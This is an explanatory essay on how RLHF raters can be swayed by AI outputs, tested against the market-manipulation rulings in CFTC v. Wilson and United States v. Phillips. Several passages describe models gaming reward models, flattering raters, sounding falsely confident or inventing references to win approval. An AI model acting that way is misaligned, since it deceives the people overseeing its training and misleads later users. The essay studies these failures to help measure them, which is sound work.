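# Persuading or manipulating the people who judge AI outputs, tested against market-manipulation law

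## How people judge AI outputs, and why market law offers a comparison

Companies that build AI language models rely on people to tell them which outputs are good. Paid raters judge outputs to help train or test a model, while ordinary users give a thumbs up or thumbs down as they use a product. Training can turn either kind of approval into a numerical reward, which a model can then gain by producing better answers or by producing answers that influence the person judging them.

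Financial law has long faced a similar problem. Large trades move prices, and most are ordinary business, so courts and regulators have had to decide which price movements amount to manipulation. Their tests depend on whether the price was artificial, what the trader intended, and whether the trader deceived anyone. It is an open question whether such tests can distinguish a persuasive AI answer from a manipulative one. Answering it first requires understanding how people's approval shapes a model.

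### From a rater's choice to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Engineers first take a model that can only continue text and train it on questions paired with good answers until it responds to questions reliably. They then collect human choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

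Suppose a user asks why a program prints 0.30000000000000004 when it adds 0.1 and 0.2, and the model generates two answers. The first correctly explains, in brief, that computers store numbers in binary, that one tenth has no exact binary form, and that the tiny error is normal. The second is longer and sounds more confident, but it wrongly attributes the error to a damaged installation and gives five numbered steps for repairing it. A rater who does not program and has forty more comparisons to finish before lunch may well pick the second because it looks thorough and offers a fix.

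The reward model gives each answer a single score. In the most common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. It is about 0.31 if the chosen answer led by one point, 0.69 if the scores were equal, and 1.31 if the chosen answer trailed by one point. Reducing the loss therefore raises the score of the chosen answer, in the example the repair steps, and lowers the score of the rejected one, the correct explanation.

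A single choice has little effect, but over thousands of choices the reward model picks up whatever features the winning answers share, which may include length, numbered steps and a confident tone as well as accuracy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the final stage as making preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less so. Engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how far training can go to raise the score. Some developers fix the set of comparisons in advance, while others keep collecting new ones during training, so their raters repeatedly judge answers that earlier ratings helped to shape.

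RLHF is now one part of a larger process. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert describes models being trained on automatic checks in areas such as mathematics, and AI models supplying many of the preferences that once came from people. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human judgment probably matters most where no automatic check exists, which is also where mistaken judgments are hardest to catch.

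### Approval as a proxy for quality

In the basic procedure, nobody tells the reward model which answer was correct. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. This hardly matters for some requests, such as Lambert's example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader's preference is almost the only basis for judging them. But the question about 0.1 and 0.2 has a right answer, and a reader's approval is only a proxy for correctness.

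A stand-in of this kind tends to become unreliable when a model is trained to score well on it. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, real quality typically improves along with the reward score for a while, then declines as the score keeps rising. Lambert gives two examples of what a model may learn in the later phase. It may write long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than shorter ones, or it may repeat rare words that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model.

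These failures have different causes. The rare words exploit a defect in the reward model, whether or not any human judge liked them. Only the confident tone influences the human raters, whose approval the reward model then predicts quite accurately. An experiment by researchers at Anthropic, which Lambert recounts, shows why this difference matters for detection. They split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a language model against the first reward model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This kind of check can expose the quirks of one reward model, but not a mistake that raters make consistently, because both halves of the data contain it.

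To find that kind of mistake, researchers need gold labels, which are trusted records of whether each output is correct that don't come from the rater under study. With these they can compute a rating gap, the share of outputs that raters approve minus the share that are correct. If raters approve 80 of 100 answers and 60 are correct, the gap is 20 percentage points. This measure is crude because wrongly approved and wrongly rejected answers cancel out, so a gap of zero can hide many errors. A large gap may also occur because raters were tired or underinformed, even if nothing in the answers misled them.

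An answer's opening, length and formatting can sway raters too much, and their preferences may shift over a long series of comparisons. Raters also like agreement, which encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests this may be because authoritative language leads raters to approve answers they would otherwise reject. The paper argues more generally that, without some constraint on behaviour, RLHF probably creates an incentive to win approval by any means that works.

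### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

A clear and correct explanation also influences the rater, so influence alone cannot be the objection. Rational persuasion changes a person's mind with honest reasons and evidence that the person can examine, as when a friend shows someone a used car's repair bills to talk them out of buying it. Deception aims to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, as when a seller winds back the car's odometer. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, as when a manager tells an employee to work on Sunday or lose the job. The threat works because the employee can still reason about the consequences of refusing.

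Manipulation is harder to define. Most people would call it manipulative for a parent to make a grown child feel guilty about spending a holiday elsewhere, even though the parent has offered no real argument, made no serious threat, and may have said nothing false. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since a person can manipulate others without giving them false beliefs.

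Philosophers disagree about what the cases have in common. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This definition fits a rater who doesn't notice that confident phrasing is swaying them. The standard objection to defining manipulation as covert, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), is that people also call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, even though these are hard to miss.

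In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for such mental states. For example, a belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and an emotion should suit the situation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept, and labels it "influencer-centered" because it defines the act by what the influencer intends. That makes it awkward to apply to a model, which may have no view about which beliefs are true. Noggle's 2025 account looks easier to apply. It defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgment. Critics doubt that all manipulative pressure works by inducing such a choice.

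Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition of manipulation, and hard cases suggest why. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and so tells them about real recent crashes. Every statement is true, but the impression of danger is misleading. An AI answer that cites only the studies favouring its conclusion could win approval in the same way.

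Conversely, an emotional appeal can influence people without seeming manipulative. Graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking may work through fear and tell the viewer nothing new, yet they do not seem clearly manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of dressing up for an interview, which gives an employer almost no rational basis for judging the candidate but strikes nobody as sinister. Lambert compares a blunt and a sympathetic AI reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation. A rater who prefers the sympathetic reply has not necessarily made an error, because reassurance may be part of what the user needed. A rule against all emotional influence would prohibit that reply, but allowing every true statement would also allow the plane-crash stories.

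### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems differ. They find a difficulty in each, and they do not settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. One can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram of the system's actions, the relevant facts about the person, and the reward, then checking whether any path from action to reward runs through the person's beliefs or preferences. Such a path is easy to find in RLHF, because the reward comes from the rater's approval. But an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with too little data or training may never act on its incentive, and an untrained system could, with tiny probability, produce manipulative text by chance. It is also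 often unclear which nodes the diagram should have.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about consciousness and does not excuse the designers. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of machine intent, but none is generally accepted, and several require access to the system's internal model of the world. If a definition of manipulation left out intent, however, a system that misled a rater once while trying out random variations would count as a manipulator.

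The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case close to RLHF, in which software tries many versions of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase some targeted behaviour. The resulting interface may have features that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. One could deny that manipulation requires intent, or insist that it does and conclude that the software does not manipulate. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by a disregard for whether the influence reveals genuine reasons to the person. A related suggestion is that the designers are at fault for taking too little care. On either of these last two views, a developer who trains on approval without checking accuracy can be faulted.

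Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, but cannot say exactly what the person must be unaware of. A rater knows that a model wrote the answer and that the rating will be used somehow, but may have no idea that earlier training favoured a certain tone because it won approval. Asking people whether they noticed the influence is unreliable, because the question can prompt them to say they did.

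Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened, and that baseline is open to dispute. One possible baseline is the person's state before the influence, but then learning anything new counts as a departure from it. Another is how the person would have changed without the system, but someone has to estimate that and decide which changes were for the worse, which can be politically contentious. Rating complicates the comparison further because the rater who approves the false repair steps loses nothing, while later users who follow them are harmed.

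### Prices and ratings

In the comparison with markets, a rating resembles a price, because each puts a number on something that people have to assess. An output's real quality resembles an asset's underlying value, and the number may not reflect either one. Reward resembles a trader's profit, because each depends on the number and can rise even when the number is misleading. This comparison has to be tested against the cases, and none of the laws or rulings at issue treats a rating as a market price.

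Parts of the analogy are weak. A trader who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it and profit from the correction, whereas a paid rater typically has no stake in the answer. Traders also keep their profits, while a model's reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model. Anyone with the right knowledge can check the answer about 0.1 and 0.2, but a court usually can't establish the true value of an asset with the same certainty. The goldfish poem, however, may have no quality apart from what readers think of it, so it is hard to say what an artificial rating of it would be.

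In market-manipulation law, the artificial-price test is whether a price failed to reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand. The intent test is whether the trader acted in order to create such a price or to mislead the market. The deception test is whether the trader gave others a false impression through words or trades. US courts include the first two in a four-part test for commodities cases. When a rater judges an AI output, the corresponding issues would be whether the rater's approval failed to match the output's quality, whether the system was in some sense aiming at that result, and whether the output gave a false signal, such as unearned certainty.

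Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States, while UK rules do not require intent. They also find no consistent rationale for why some trading practices are lawful and others are not. The difference over intent matters more for a model than for a human trader, because researchers have no accepted way to measure a model's intent. A case under a rule like the American one could fail because intent couldn't be proven, even if the effect on raters was clear, while a regulator under a rule like the British one could focus on the false impression and its effect.

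## A trader who moved a price towards its true value: CFTC v. Wilson (2018)

In 2011 the trading firm DRW Investments spent about seven months pushing up a price that determined how much cash it received each day, as its head, Donald Wilson, admitted. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and swaps, sued Wilson and the firm for manipulation. It lost because it could not show that the resulting price was wrong.

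### The contract and the settlement window

In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that follows the market. Both rates apply to a notional sum, which is used only to calculate the payments. The side paying the fixed rate, here called the long side, gains when interest rates rise. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms negotiated almost all swaps privately. US reforms then moved some types onto exchanges. In 2010, one exchange listed the contract in this case, the IDEX USD Three-Month Interest Rate Swap Futures Contract, as an alternative to private swaps.

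Traders on the exchange settled gains and losses in cash every day, which gave the long side a small advantage. Suppose interest rates are 3% and equally likely to rise to 4% or fall to 2%, and the long side gains $1 million if they rise and loses $1 million if they fall. After a rise, it can invest the million at 4% and earn $40,000 over the next year. After a fall, it can borrow the million at 2%, which costs $20,000 over the year. Interest therefore puts the long side $10,000 ahead on average. Private swaps largely lacked this advantage, because a party holding the other's cash as collateral usually paid interest on it.

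Traders call this the convexity effect. Aitan Goelman, who directed the CFTC's enforcement division during part of the litigation, writes in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove* that long positions on the exchange were arguably worth considerably more than equivalent private swaps. DRW believed other traders had missed the effect, and at the end of 2010 it built up a large long position.

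The contract's daily cash flow depended on a settlement price. The exchange calculated this price from electronic bids that traders entered between 2:45 and 3:00 p.m. If there were no bids, it used rates from the private market, which did not include the convexity effect. The price therefore stayed below what DRW thought the contract was worth.

Wilson acquired software for sending bids straight to the exchange, and in the first half of 2011 DRW submitted more than 2,500 of them. None led to a trade, but they raised the settlement price, which increased the value of DRW's position. In announcing the charges, the CFTC (2013) called this "banging the close", which meant concentrating bids in the minutes that set the closing price. It put the position's notional value at more than $350 million and alleged that DRW had caused artificial prices on at least 118 trading days, affecting more than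 1,000 futures contracts. It also said that DRW made at least $20 million and that the firms on the other side lost the same amount.

### Why the regulator lost

The CFTC sued under the older of its two main powers against manipulation, which required it to prove that the defendants could influence the market price, that an artificial price existed, that the defendants caused it, and that they specifically intended to cause it. Recklessness is not enough, according to a summary of the law on vLex.

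Judge Richard Sullivan heard the case without a jury and ruled on 30 November 2018. He found for the defendants on every claim, including attempted manipulation, according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra. DRW clearly could influence the price, and nobody disputed that it expected its bids to raise the settlement price. The rest of the case depended on whether the higher price was artificial. If it wasn't, DRW could not have caused an artificial price. The claim of attempted manipulation also fails, because a trader aiming for what he believes is the correct price does not intend to create an artificial one.

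The CFTC's expert could not state a fair value for the contract, so the court had no figure to compare with the settlement prices. The agency argued instead that the price was artificial because DRW had effectively set it, in place of the natural forces of supply and demand. Sullivan called this argument circular. A bid is a form of demand, so the CFTC needed a reason to treat DRW's bids as illegitimate, and the reason it gave was that DRW wanted to move the price. But the law prohibits an intent to create an artificial price, so the CFTC was relying on an intent that it could not prove without already showing that the price was artificial.

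Sullivan also gave great weight to DRW's willingness to trade at the prices it bid. The CFTC had stressed that DRW regularly cancelled its bids, but a firm that would be glad to buy at the price it bids is not pretending to want the contract. Goelman's reading is that Sullivan also thought DRW was right about the contract's value. The judge wrote, "It is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction." The CFTC (2019) decided not to appeal.

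### A circular definition

Goelman accepts that the CFTC's argument was circular but blames the law. In a 1982 decision, *In re Indiana Farm Bureau*, the agency defined an artificial price as one that does not reflect the market or economic forces of supply and demand. Later cases give little guidance on which forces count, especially in a market with few traders.

The difficulty is much older than swaps. *The Doctrinal Quandary of Manipulative Practices in Securities Markets* (Dolgopolov, 2019) traces it to a 1913 congressional report, which objected that stock prices were moved "without regard to the real value of the securities" but left unclear what made a price movement artificial. A cotton trader once told a Senate committee that people used the word "manipulation" for any market operation that didn't suit them.

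In 2012, another New York court had suggested that a price can count as artificial if the defendant's conduct pushed it up. This test avoids having to find a fair value, but it covers far too much, because almost any large purchase raises the price. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, argues that manipulation distorts prices "rather than merely moves them", and defines it as intentional conduct that makes market prices diverge from their competitive level or widens an existing divergence. Someone who trades on better information also moves the price, but usually towards that level. Under this definition, DRW did not manipulate the price if it was right about the convexity effect, but a court still has to decide whether it was.

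Goelman worries that this makes the defence too easy. Most traders can give a reason why the price they want is the true one, and most defendants can find an economist to agree. The government would then have to prove that the reason was a pretext, which is hard to do. Goelman had led the division that was bringing the case, so some disappointment is to be expected, but his objection is serious.

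The damage this does depends on what other evidence is available. Pirrong shows that there can be plenty in a corner, where a trader demands delivery of more of a commodity than is readily available and makes others pay heavily to get out of their contracts. During corners in 1903 and 1909–10, English spinners shipped cotton to the United States because the price there was so distorted, then shipped it back when the corner ended. People could see that something was wrong without knowing the true price of cotton. Prices in the cornered market also tend to collapse afterwards.

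A trader's costs can also point to intent. In a 1989 soybean case, the firm Ferruzzi took delivery of soybeans that cost about 30 cents a bushel more than those it could have bought on the open market. Pirrong treats paying more than necessary as strong evidence of manipulative intent. Ledgerwood and Carpenter go further in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2012), arguing that such uneconomic behaviour both puts false information into the market and contributes to an artificial price. Evidence about costs probably would not have helped the CFTC against DRW, which was bidding for something it thought was cheap.

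### Accuracy and liquidity

Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, propose that a trading strategy should count as illegal manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that undermines economic efficiency. The scheme must both make prices less accurate as signals of where resources should go and make the market less liquid, so that other people find it harder or more expensive to pass on risk by trading.

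They require harm to both price accuracy and liquidity because ordinary trading often harms one while helping the other. An investor with private information makes prices more accurate but makes others warier of trading. An airline buying fuel contracts to protect itself against a price rise may push the price away from its proper level, but gives sellers someone to trade with. In lecture slides from 2009, Kyle and Viswanathan fit their definition to the four-part test. They interpret an artificial price as an inaccurate price in a market whose liquidity the scheme has damaged, and specific intent as the intent to pursue such a scheme.

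This removes the circularity, since the harm no longer depends on who set the price or why, but we still need to know what the contract was worth. If the convexity argument was right, DRW made the settlement price more accurate and falls outside the definition. Even if the argument was wrong, DRW might fall outside it, because offering to buy in a thin market arguably makes that market more liquid. Genuine willingness to trade also matters. The slides describe quoting fake prices to influence a cash-settled contract as illegal, but count it as manipulation only if it affects later trading opportunities.

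A counterargument is that people may stay away from a market if they suspect that someone controls the closing price. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2011), in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, tested this in an experimental market, giving manipulators incentives like those in many real cases. The manipulators made prices less accurate and the market less liquid, and the possibility of manipulation alone reduced liquidity. Unlike a typical manipulator, DRW had a plausible reason to think the existing price was wrong, so the experiment doesn't settle the case against it. But it suggests that manipulation can harm liquidity beyond the manipulator's own trades.

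Kyle and Viswanathan also distinguish an accurate price from a predictable one. When a trader squeezes a market, prices may correctly reflect the chance that the squeeze will succeed and still cause goods to be sent to the wrong place. A reward model that accurately predicts misguided approval fails in much the same way.

### Measuring an artificial rating

For questions with a right answer, gold labels can provide a measure of value that doesn't depend on who moved the price or rating, or why. The CFTC's expert could not provide such a measure. The artificial-price test then becomes a comparison between what raters approve and what is correct.

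Suppose that before training, raters approve 60 of a model's 100 answers and 50 are correct, so the rating gap is 10 percentage points. After training, they approve 75. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many answers are now correct.

| Hypothetical case | Approved | Correct | Rating gap | Lowest possible false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 50 | 10 points | 10 of 50 wrong answers (20%) |
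| After training, better answers | 75 | 65 | 10 points | 10 of 35 wrong answers (29%) |
| After training, no better answers | 75 | 50 | 25 points | 25 of 50 wrong answers (50%) |

If 65 answers are now correct, accuracy has risen as much as approval and the gap is still 10 points. If only 50 are correct, the 15 extra approvals don't reflect any improvement in accuracy, and the gap has grown to 25 points. A developer who looked only at approval would see the same gain in both cases.

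In *Wilson*, the judge thought the price started too low, which neither outcome quite matches. For a closer parallel, suppose that raters at first approve only 40 of 100 answers although 50 are correct, because some of the correct ones are too terse to follow. Training makes the explanations clearer without making any more answers correct, and approval rises to 50. The model has gained ten approvals through presentation alone, yet the gap has gone from minus 10 to zero. On Sullivan's reasoning, this would not be an artificial rating, even if the developer had set out to raise approval. That assumes the ten extra approvals went to correct answers, which the gap alone cannot show.

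To see why, split the two totals. The approved answers are the correct ones that raters approved plus the wrong ones they approved. The correct answers are the correct ones that raters approved plus the correct ones they rejected. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves:

rating gap = (wrong answers approved − correct answers rejected) / all answers

The original gap of 10 points could therefore come from 10 wrong approvals and no wrong rejections, or from 30 wrong approvals and 20 wrong rejections. The same is true after training. Suppose 65 answers are now correct, and raters approve 45 of them along with 30 of the 35 wrong ones. They still approve 75 in all, so the gap is still 10 points, but they approve 86% of the wrong answers and would be almost useless for catching errors.

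A developer therefore needs to report both the gap and the false-approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Researchers have since measured this rate in real models before and after RLHF. The figures in the table assume that raters approve every correct answer, which gives the lowest false-approval rate consistent with the totals.

Even this rate needs care, because it can rise when the number of wrong approvals hasn't changed. In the middle row it rises from 20% to 29% because there are fewer wrong answers. The model may have become better at hiding its errors, or training may have removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. The share of approved answers that are wrong, which is what matters to a user who sees only approved answers, falls from 17% to 13%. It is safest to publish all four counts: correct and wrong answers, approved and rejected. With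 only 100 answers, a change of a few points may also be chance.

The other half of Kyle and Viswanathan's definition, liquidity, is harder to apply to ratings because nobody trades them. The nearest equivalent may be how easily a rater can judge an answer by signs such as a citation or an admission of doubt. If a model learns to produce these signs whether or not its answer is right, raters have to check every answer, including the honest ones. Kyle and Viswanathan describe a similar effect in markets. When a manipulator uses fake transactions to make a market look busy, other traders can no longer rely on public data to tell how easily they could sell.

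### The check that raters lack

DRW's bids were open to anyone. A trader who thought a bid was too high could have sold the contract to DRW at that price and profited if the price later fell. Nobody did, which is some evidence that the bids were reasonable. The evidence isn't strong, because the market was so thin that few firms may have been watching.

In the experiment by Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, ordinary traders tried to make money by counteracting the manipulators. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a manipulator who wants the price to reach a target that the other traders don't know. The more uncertain that target is, the more an informed trader can earn by trading against the manipulator, so more people make the effort to become informed. On average, the price can end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

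Rating has no built-in incentive like the trader's. A rater who works out that the advice to repair a damaged installation is wrong cannot profit by betting against that answer. If raters are paid per comparison, the ten minutes spent checking how computers store decimals may even cost them money. A developer could offer a bonus for each error found, which would give raters an incentive closer to a trader's. But someone would still have to check which reported errors were real, and that again requires gold labels.

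### Where the test gives out

Many requests have no gold label. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure office job and become a nurse, and the model's reply wins more approval after training than before. Sensible advisers could disagree about what the reply should have said. The developer can claim that the higher approval is deserved, and there may be no figure to disprove it. Goelman fears that any trader can make the same claim about a price. With the goldfish poem, there may be no error to find.

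Indirect evidence of the kind Pirrong uses for corners might help a little. A developer could ask the same users months later whether they still approve of the advice. A sharp fall in approval would resemble the drop in price after a corner, but it would be harder to interpret because people also regret good advice when they have bad luck.

An honest mistake can also widen the gap. A model whose training text contains an outdated medical guideline may state the old dose fluently and cite the guideline correctly, and raters who are not doctors will approve it. The rating is then too high although nobody tried to mislead the raters, so a change in the rating gap cannot distinguish an honest mistake from manipulation. Kyle and Viswanathan discuss a company head whose optimism drives up the share price without a single provably false statement. They admit that such cases are hard to prosecute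 because a scheme can look like sincere enthusiasm. The requirement of specific intent protects the honest optimist, and courts can probe intent in other ways, for example by asking whether the trader would have made the same trade without any aim to mislead.

A model can also win approval for a correct answer by deception. It might correctly explain why a computer does not add 0.1 and 0.2 to exactly 0.3, then invent a textbook reference to support the explanation. If the reference persuades a doubtful rater, the answer is both correct and approved, so the invention makes the gap and the false-approval rate look better. A price test would also miss this kind of deception, because a trader could push a price to its true value by spreading a false rumour.

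US commodities law now has a separate rule for deception. Rule 180.1, which the CFTC adopted in 2011, prohibits intentionally or recklessly using a manipulative device or making a misleading statement of material fact in connection with a swap or futures contract. The rule's text does not require an artificial price, so the agency does not have to prove what the swap or contract was really worth. The rule came too late to cover DRW's conduct, and Goelman thinks the firm's openness about its view of the contract would probably have defeated such a charge anyway. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) describes a recent case in which the CFTC used the rule against a former congressman. According to the agency's order, he bought swaps and then made public statements, including material misrepresentations, to move their price in his favour.

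## A trader who forced an exchange rate through a barrier: United States v. Phillips (2025)

In December 2017 Neil Phillips, a British hedge fund manager, sold $725 million in under an hour to push the dollar below 12.50 South African rand, because his fund held a contract that would then pay it $20 million. The trades were real, and the prosecution did not depend on any false statement. In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld his criminal conviction under Rule 180.1.

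### The option and the holiday trades

Phillips co-founded the fund, Glen Point Capital. In October 2017, when a dollar bought about 14 rand, he expected Cyril Ramaphosa to win the leadership of South Africa's ruling party that December and the rand to strengthen as a result. The fund paid about $2 million for a one-touch barrier option, which would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 rand at any moment before the option expired on 2 January. A one-second dip to 12.499 would earn the same payout as a collapse of the dollar, but the fund would receive nothing if the rate never fell below 12.50.

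Ramaphosa won on 18 December. The rate fell as low as 12.52, then rose and moved between 12.70 and 12.90. Two days later Phillips told an employee that they might need to trade to lower the rate, and that if it reached 12.55 they should force it through 12.50 that night. The rate did not get that far.

At about two in the morning on 26 December, Phillips, who was in South Africa, contacted a banker in Singapore. Few people were trading because American and European markets were closed for the holiday. He wrote that his "aim" was to "trade thru" 12.50, and he told the banker to accept whatever prices buyers were offering. A trader who had worked under Phillips later testified that Phillips had never given him that instruction. Selling the first $25 million moved the rate from about 12.58 to 12.5675. Selling another $50 million and then $200 million more did not push it through 12.50, so Phillips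 told the banker to keep selling in batches of $100 million. When the rate touched 12.499, he told the banker to stop and get proof of the price.

The fund now held nearly 9 billion rand that Phillips did not want. A few hours later he told the employee that they would have to start selling it at some point, but by then the rate had rebounded to 12.545. If the fund had sold its dollars at an average of 12.53 rand, buying them all back at 12.545 would have lost about $0.9 million, which was small compared with the payout.

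The fund ended up doing better than that because the rand kept rising. By 28 December the rate was about 12.27, and Phillips had the fund sell another $35 million to trigger a second option at 12.25. A few hours later he had it sell most of the rand. The first option would probably have paid out by then even if he had done nothing on the 26th.

A Morgan Stanley company in the United States ultimately bore the $20 million loss. The jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud and acquitted him of conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to time served, two years of supervised release and a $1 million fine.

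### How a real trade can send a false signal

Open-market manipulation means influencing a price through real trades on an open market, without false statements. Such trades can look exactly like ordinary business. The Second Circuit relied on its 2007 decision in *ATSI Communications v. Shaar Fund*, which concerned short selling, the sale of borrowed shares. Short selling, even in large volumes, is manipulative only when some further element makes it a way of misleading people about what other traders think a security is worth. In *Phillips*, the court said that element is fraudulent intent.

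An exchange rate normally reflects what buyers and sellers think two currencies are worth, so a sudden demand for 9 billion rand suggests that somebody values rand highly. But Phillips wanted the rate to fall below 12.50 for an instant. The trial judge told the jury that an act is manipulative if it is designed to deceive others by sending a false pricing signal to the market. The judge added that a transaction is not manipulative when the market is fully aware of its terms and purposes.

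Phillips's forecast that the rand would rise doesn't explain the size of his purchase or the hour at which he made it, even if the forecast was sincere and correct. The signal also misled the option's counterparty in a more specific way. Bankers from Morgan Stanley and from JPMorgan, which had guaranteed the payout, testified that they would want to know if someone had traded to trigger the option, and that this could affect whether they paid. The prosecution had to show only that the deception would have mattered to a reasonable bank, not that it had influenced either of these two.

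### Why the government did not need an artificial price

Phillips argued that the jury should also have had to find that he created an artificial exchange rate, as the older four-part test requires. The Second Circuit replied that Congress had changed the law in 2010. Congress kept the older provision and its test, which can reach a trader who abuses market power without deceiving anyone, and added a prohibition on manipulative or deceptive devices. It modelled the new prohibition on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main anti-fraud provision for US securities.

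Several appeals courts had already held that a violation of section 10(b) does not require an artificial price. When the CFTC adopted Rule 180.1, it likewise said that a violation could occur without any effect on the market or the price.

This probably made the case much easier. The rebound to 12.545 suggests that Phillips distorted the rate only slightly, and two days later the rand was stronger than the level he had forced. A defence expert could have argued that 12.499 was closer to the rand's true value than 12.58, much as DRW defended its bids. That argument would not have helped Phillips under the fraud rule unless it showed that he had traded for that reason.

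Phillips then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers Fisher, Hecker and colleagues asked whether a conviction could rest on currency trades that the statute exempts from regulation. They also asked whether the statute reaches a foreign fund's contract whenever an American bank acts as its broker or bears the final risk. They did not ask the Court to review the intent test. The Court declined the case without comment in its *Order List* (2026) of 22 June. Such a refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it.

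### The but-for test

Scienter is the guilty state of mind that a legal claim requires. Rule 180.1 covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, but to convict Phillips on the criminal charge, the jury had to find that he acted knowingly, with an intent to defraud, and willfully, which the judge defined as having a purpose to disobey or disregard the law.

Traders often have several reasons for a trade, so the judge also told the jury how to treat mixed motives. A trade is manipulative if the trader would not have made it at that time and in that manner without the intent to mislead. It is not manipulative if the trader would have made it at the same time and in the same manner for a legitimate purpose, even if the trader also wanted to mislead someone. Knowing that a trade will move the price does not by itself make the trade manipulative.

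Phillips's expert suggested that he might have been buying rand for a legitimate purpose, a strategy called replacing delta. Once the option paid out, the fund would no longer gain from further rises in the rand, and buying rand would keep that exposure. Under the but-for test, this explanation had to account for the details of the trades. It did not obviously explain why he accepted any price on offer in the middle of a holiday night, or why he stopped as soon as the rate passed 12.50. A government expert testified that the trades did not fit the strategy.

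Phillips had wanted the jury to convict only if deceiving the counterparty was his sole purpose. Suppose a manager wants $100 million worth of rand as an investment and would normally buy it over a week. Instead, the manager buys $700 million worth in one night to trigger an option, then keeps $100 million worth. A jury applying a sole-purpose rule would acquit because the investment was a genuine purpose, but a jury applying the but-for test would convict because the amount and timing depended on the plan to trigger the option. If the manager had bought only the $100 million worth over the usual week, while hoping that it would trigger the option, the jury would acquit under either test.

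The Second Circuit held that the sole-purpose standard misstated the law. Crimes of this kind usually require only that deception be one of the defendant's reasons, and when Congress wants to punish only a sole purpose, it says so in the statute. The judges knew of no commodities or securities fraud case that had applied such a standard. They also thought the jury instructions as a whole were "virtually indistinguishable" from what Phillips had requested, because the jury had to find that he traded for the purpose of affecting the rate and defrauding a counterparty. These two points are in some tension, which leaves some doubt about how the court would treat a trader with a substantial investment purpose.

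Phillips's lawyers also raised the example of iceberg orders, in which a trader splits a large order into small ones to hide its size. The trader would not split the order except to conceal its size, yet the practice is accepted. The court answered that an iceberg order is criminal only with proof of fraudulent intent and willfulness. Answering the but-for question therefore shows whether an aim made a difference to the trade, but someone still has to decide whether that aim was fraudulent.

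### Can intent separate lawful trades from unlawful ones?

The same court had once been much more doubtful about such prosecutions. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) describes the best-known example, *United States v. Mulheren* (1991). The investors Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn held a large stake in Gulf & Western, whose chairman had offered to buy back Boesky's shares at the market price. When the shares stood at $44.75, Boesky told the trader John Mulheren that it would be great if they traded at $45, and Mulheren replied, "I understand."

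The next morning, Mulheren's firm ordered 75,000 shares and the price rose to $45. Within ten minutes, Boesky and Icahn called to sell the company 6,715,700 shares. The extra 25 cents a share brought them about $1.68 million, while Mulheren lost $64,406 on his own purchases. A jury convicted Mulheren, but the appeals court overturned the verdict because it found too little evidence that he had acted on Boesky's behalf. The judges also had "misgivings" about the theory that buying shares solely to affect their price could be a crime, and noted that he had bought openly. Phillips's calls and messages gave his prosecutors the evidence of purpose that was missing against Mulheren.

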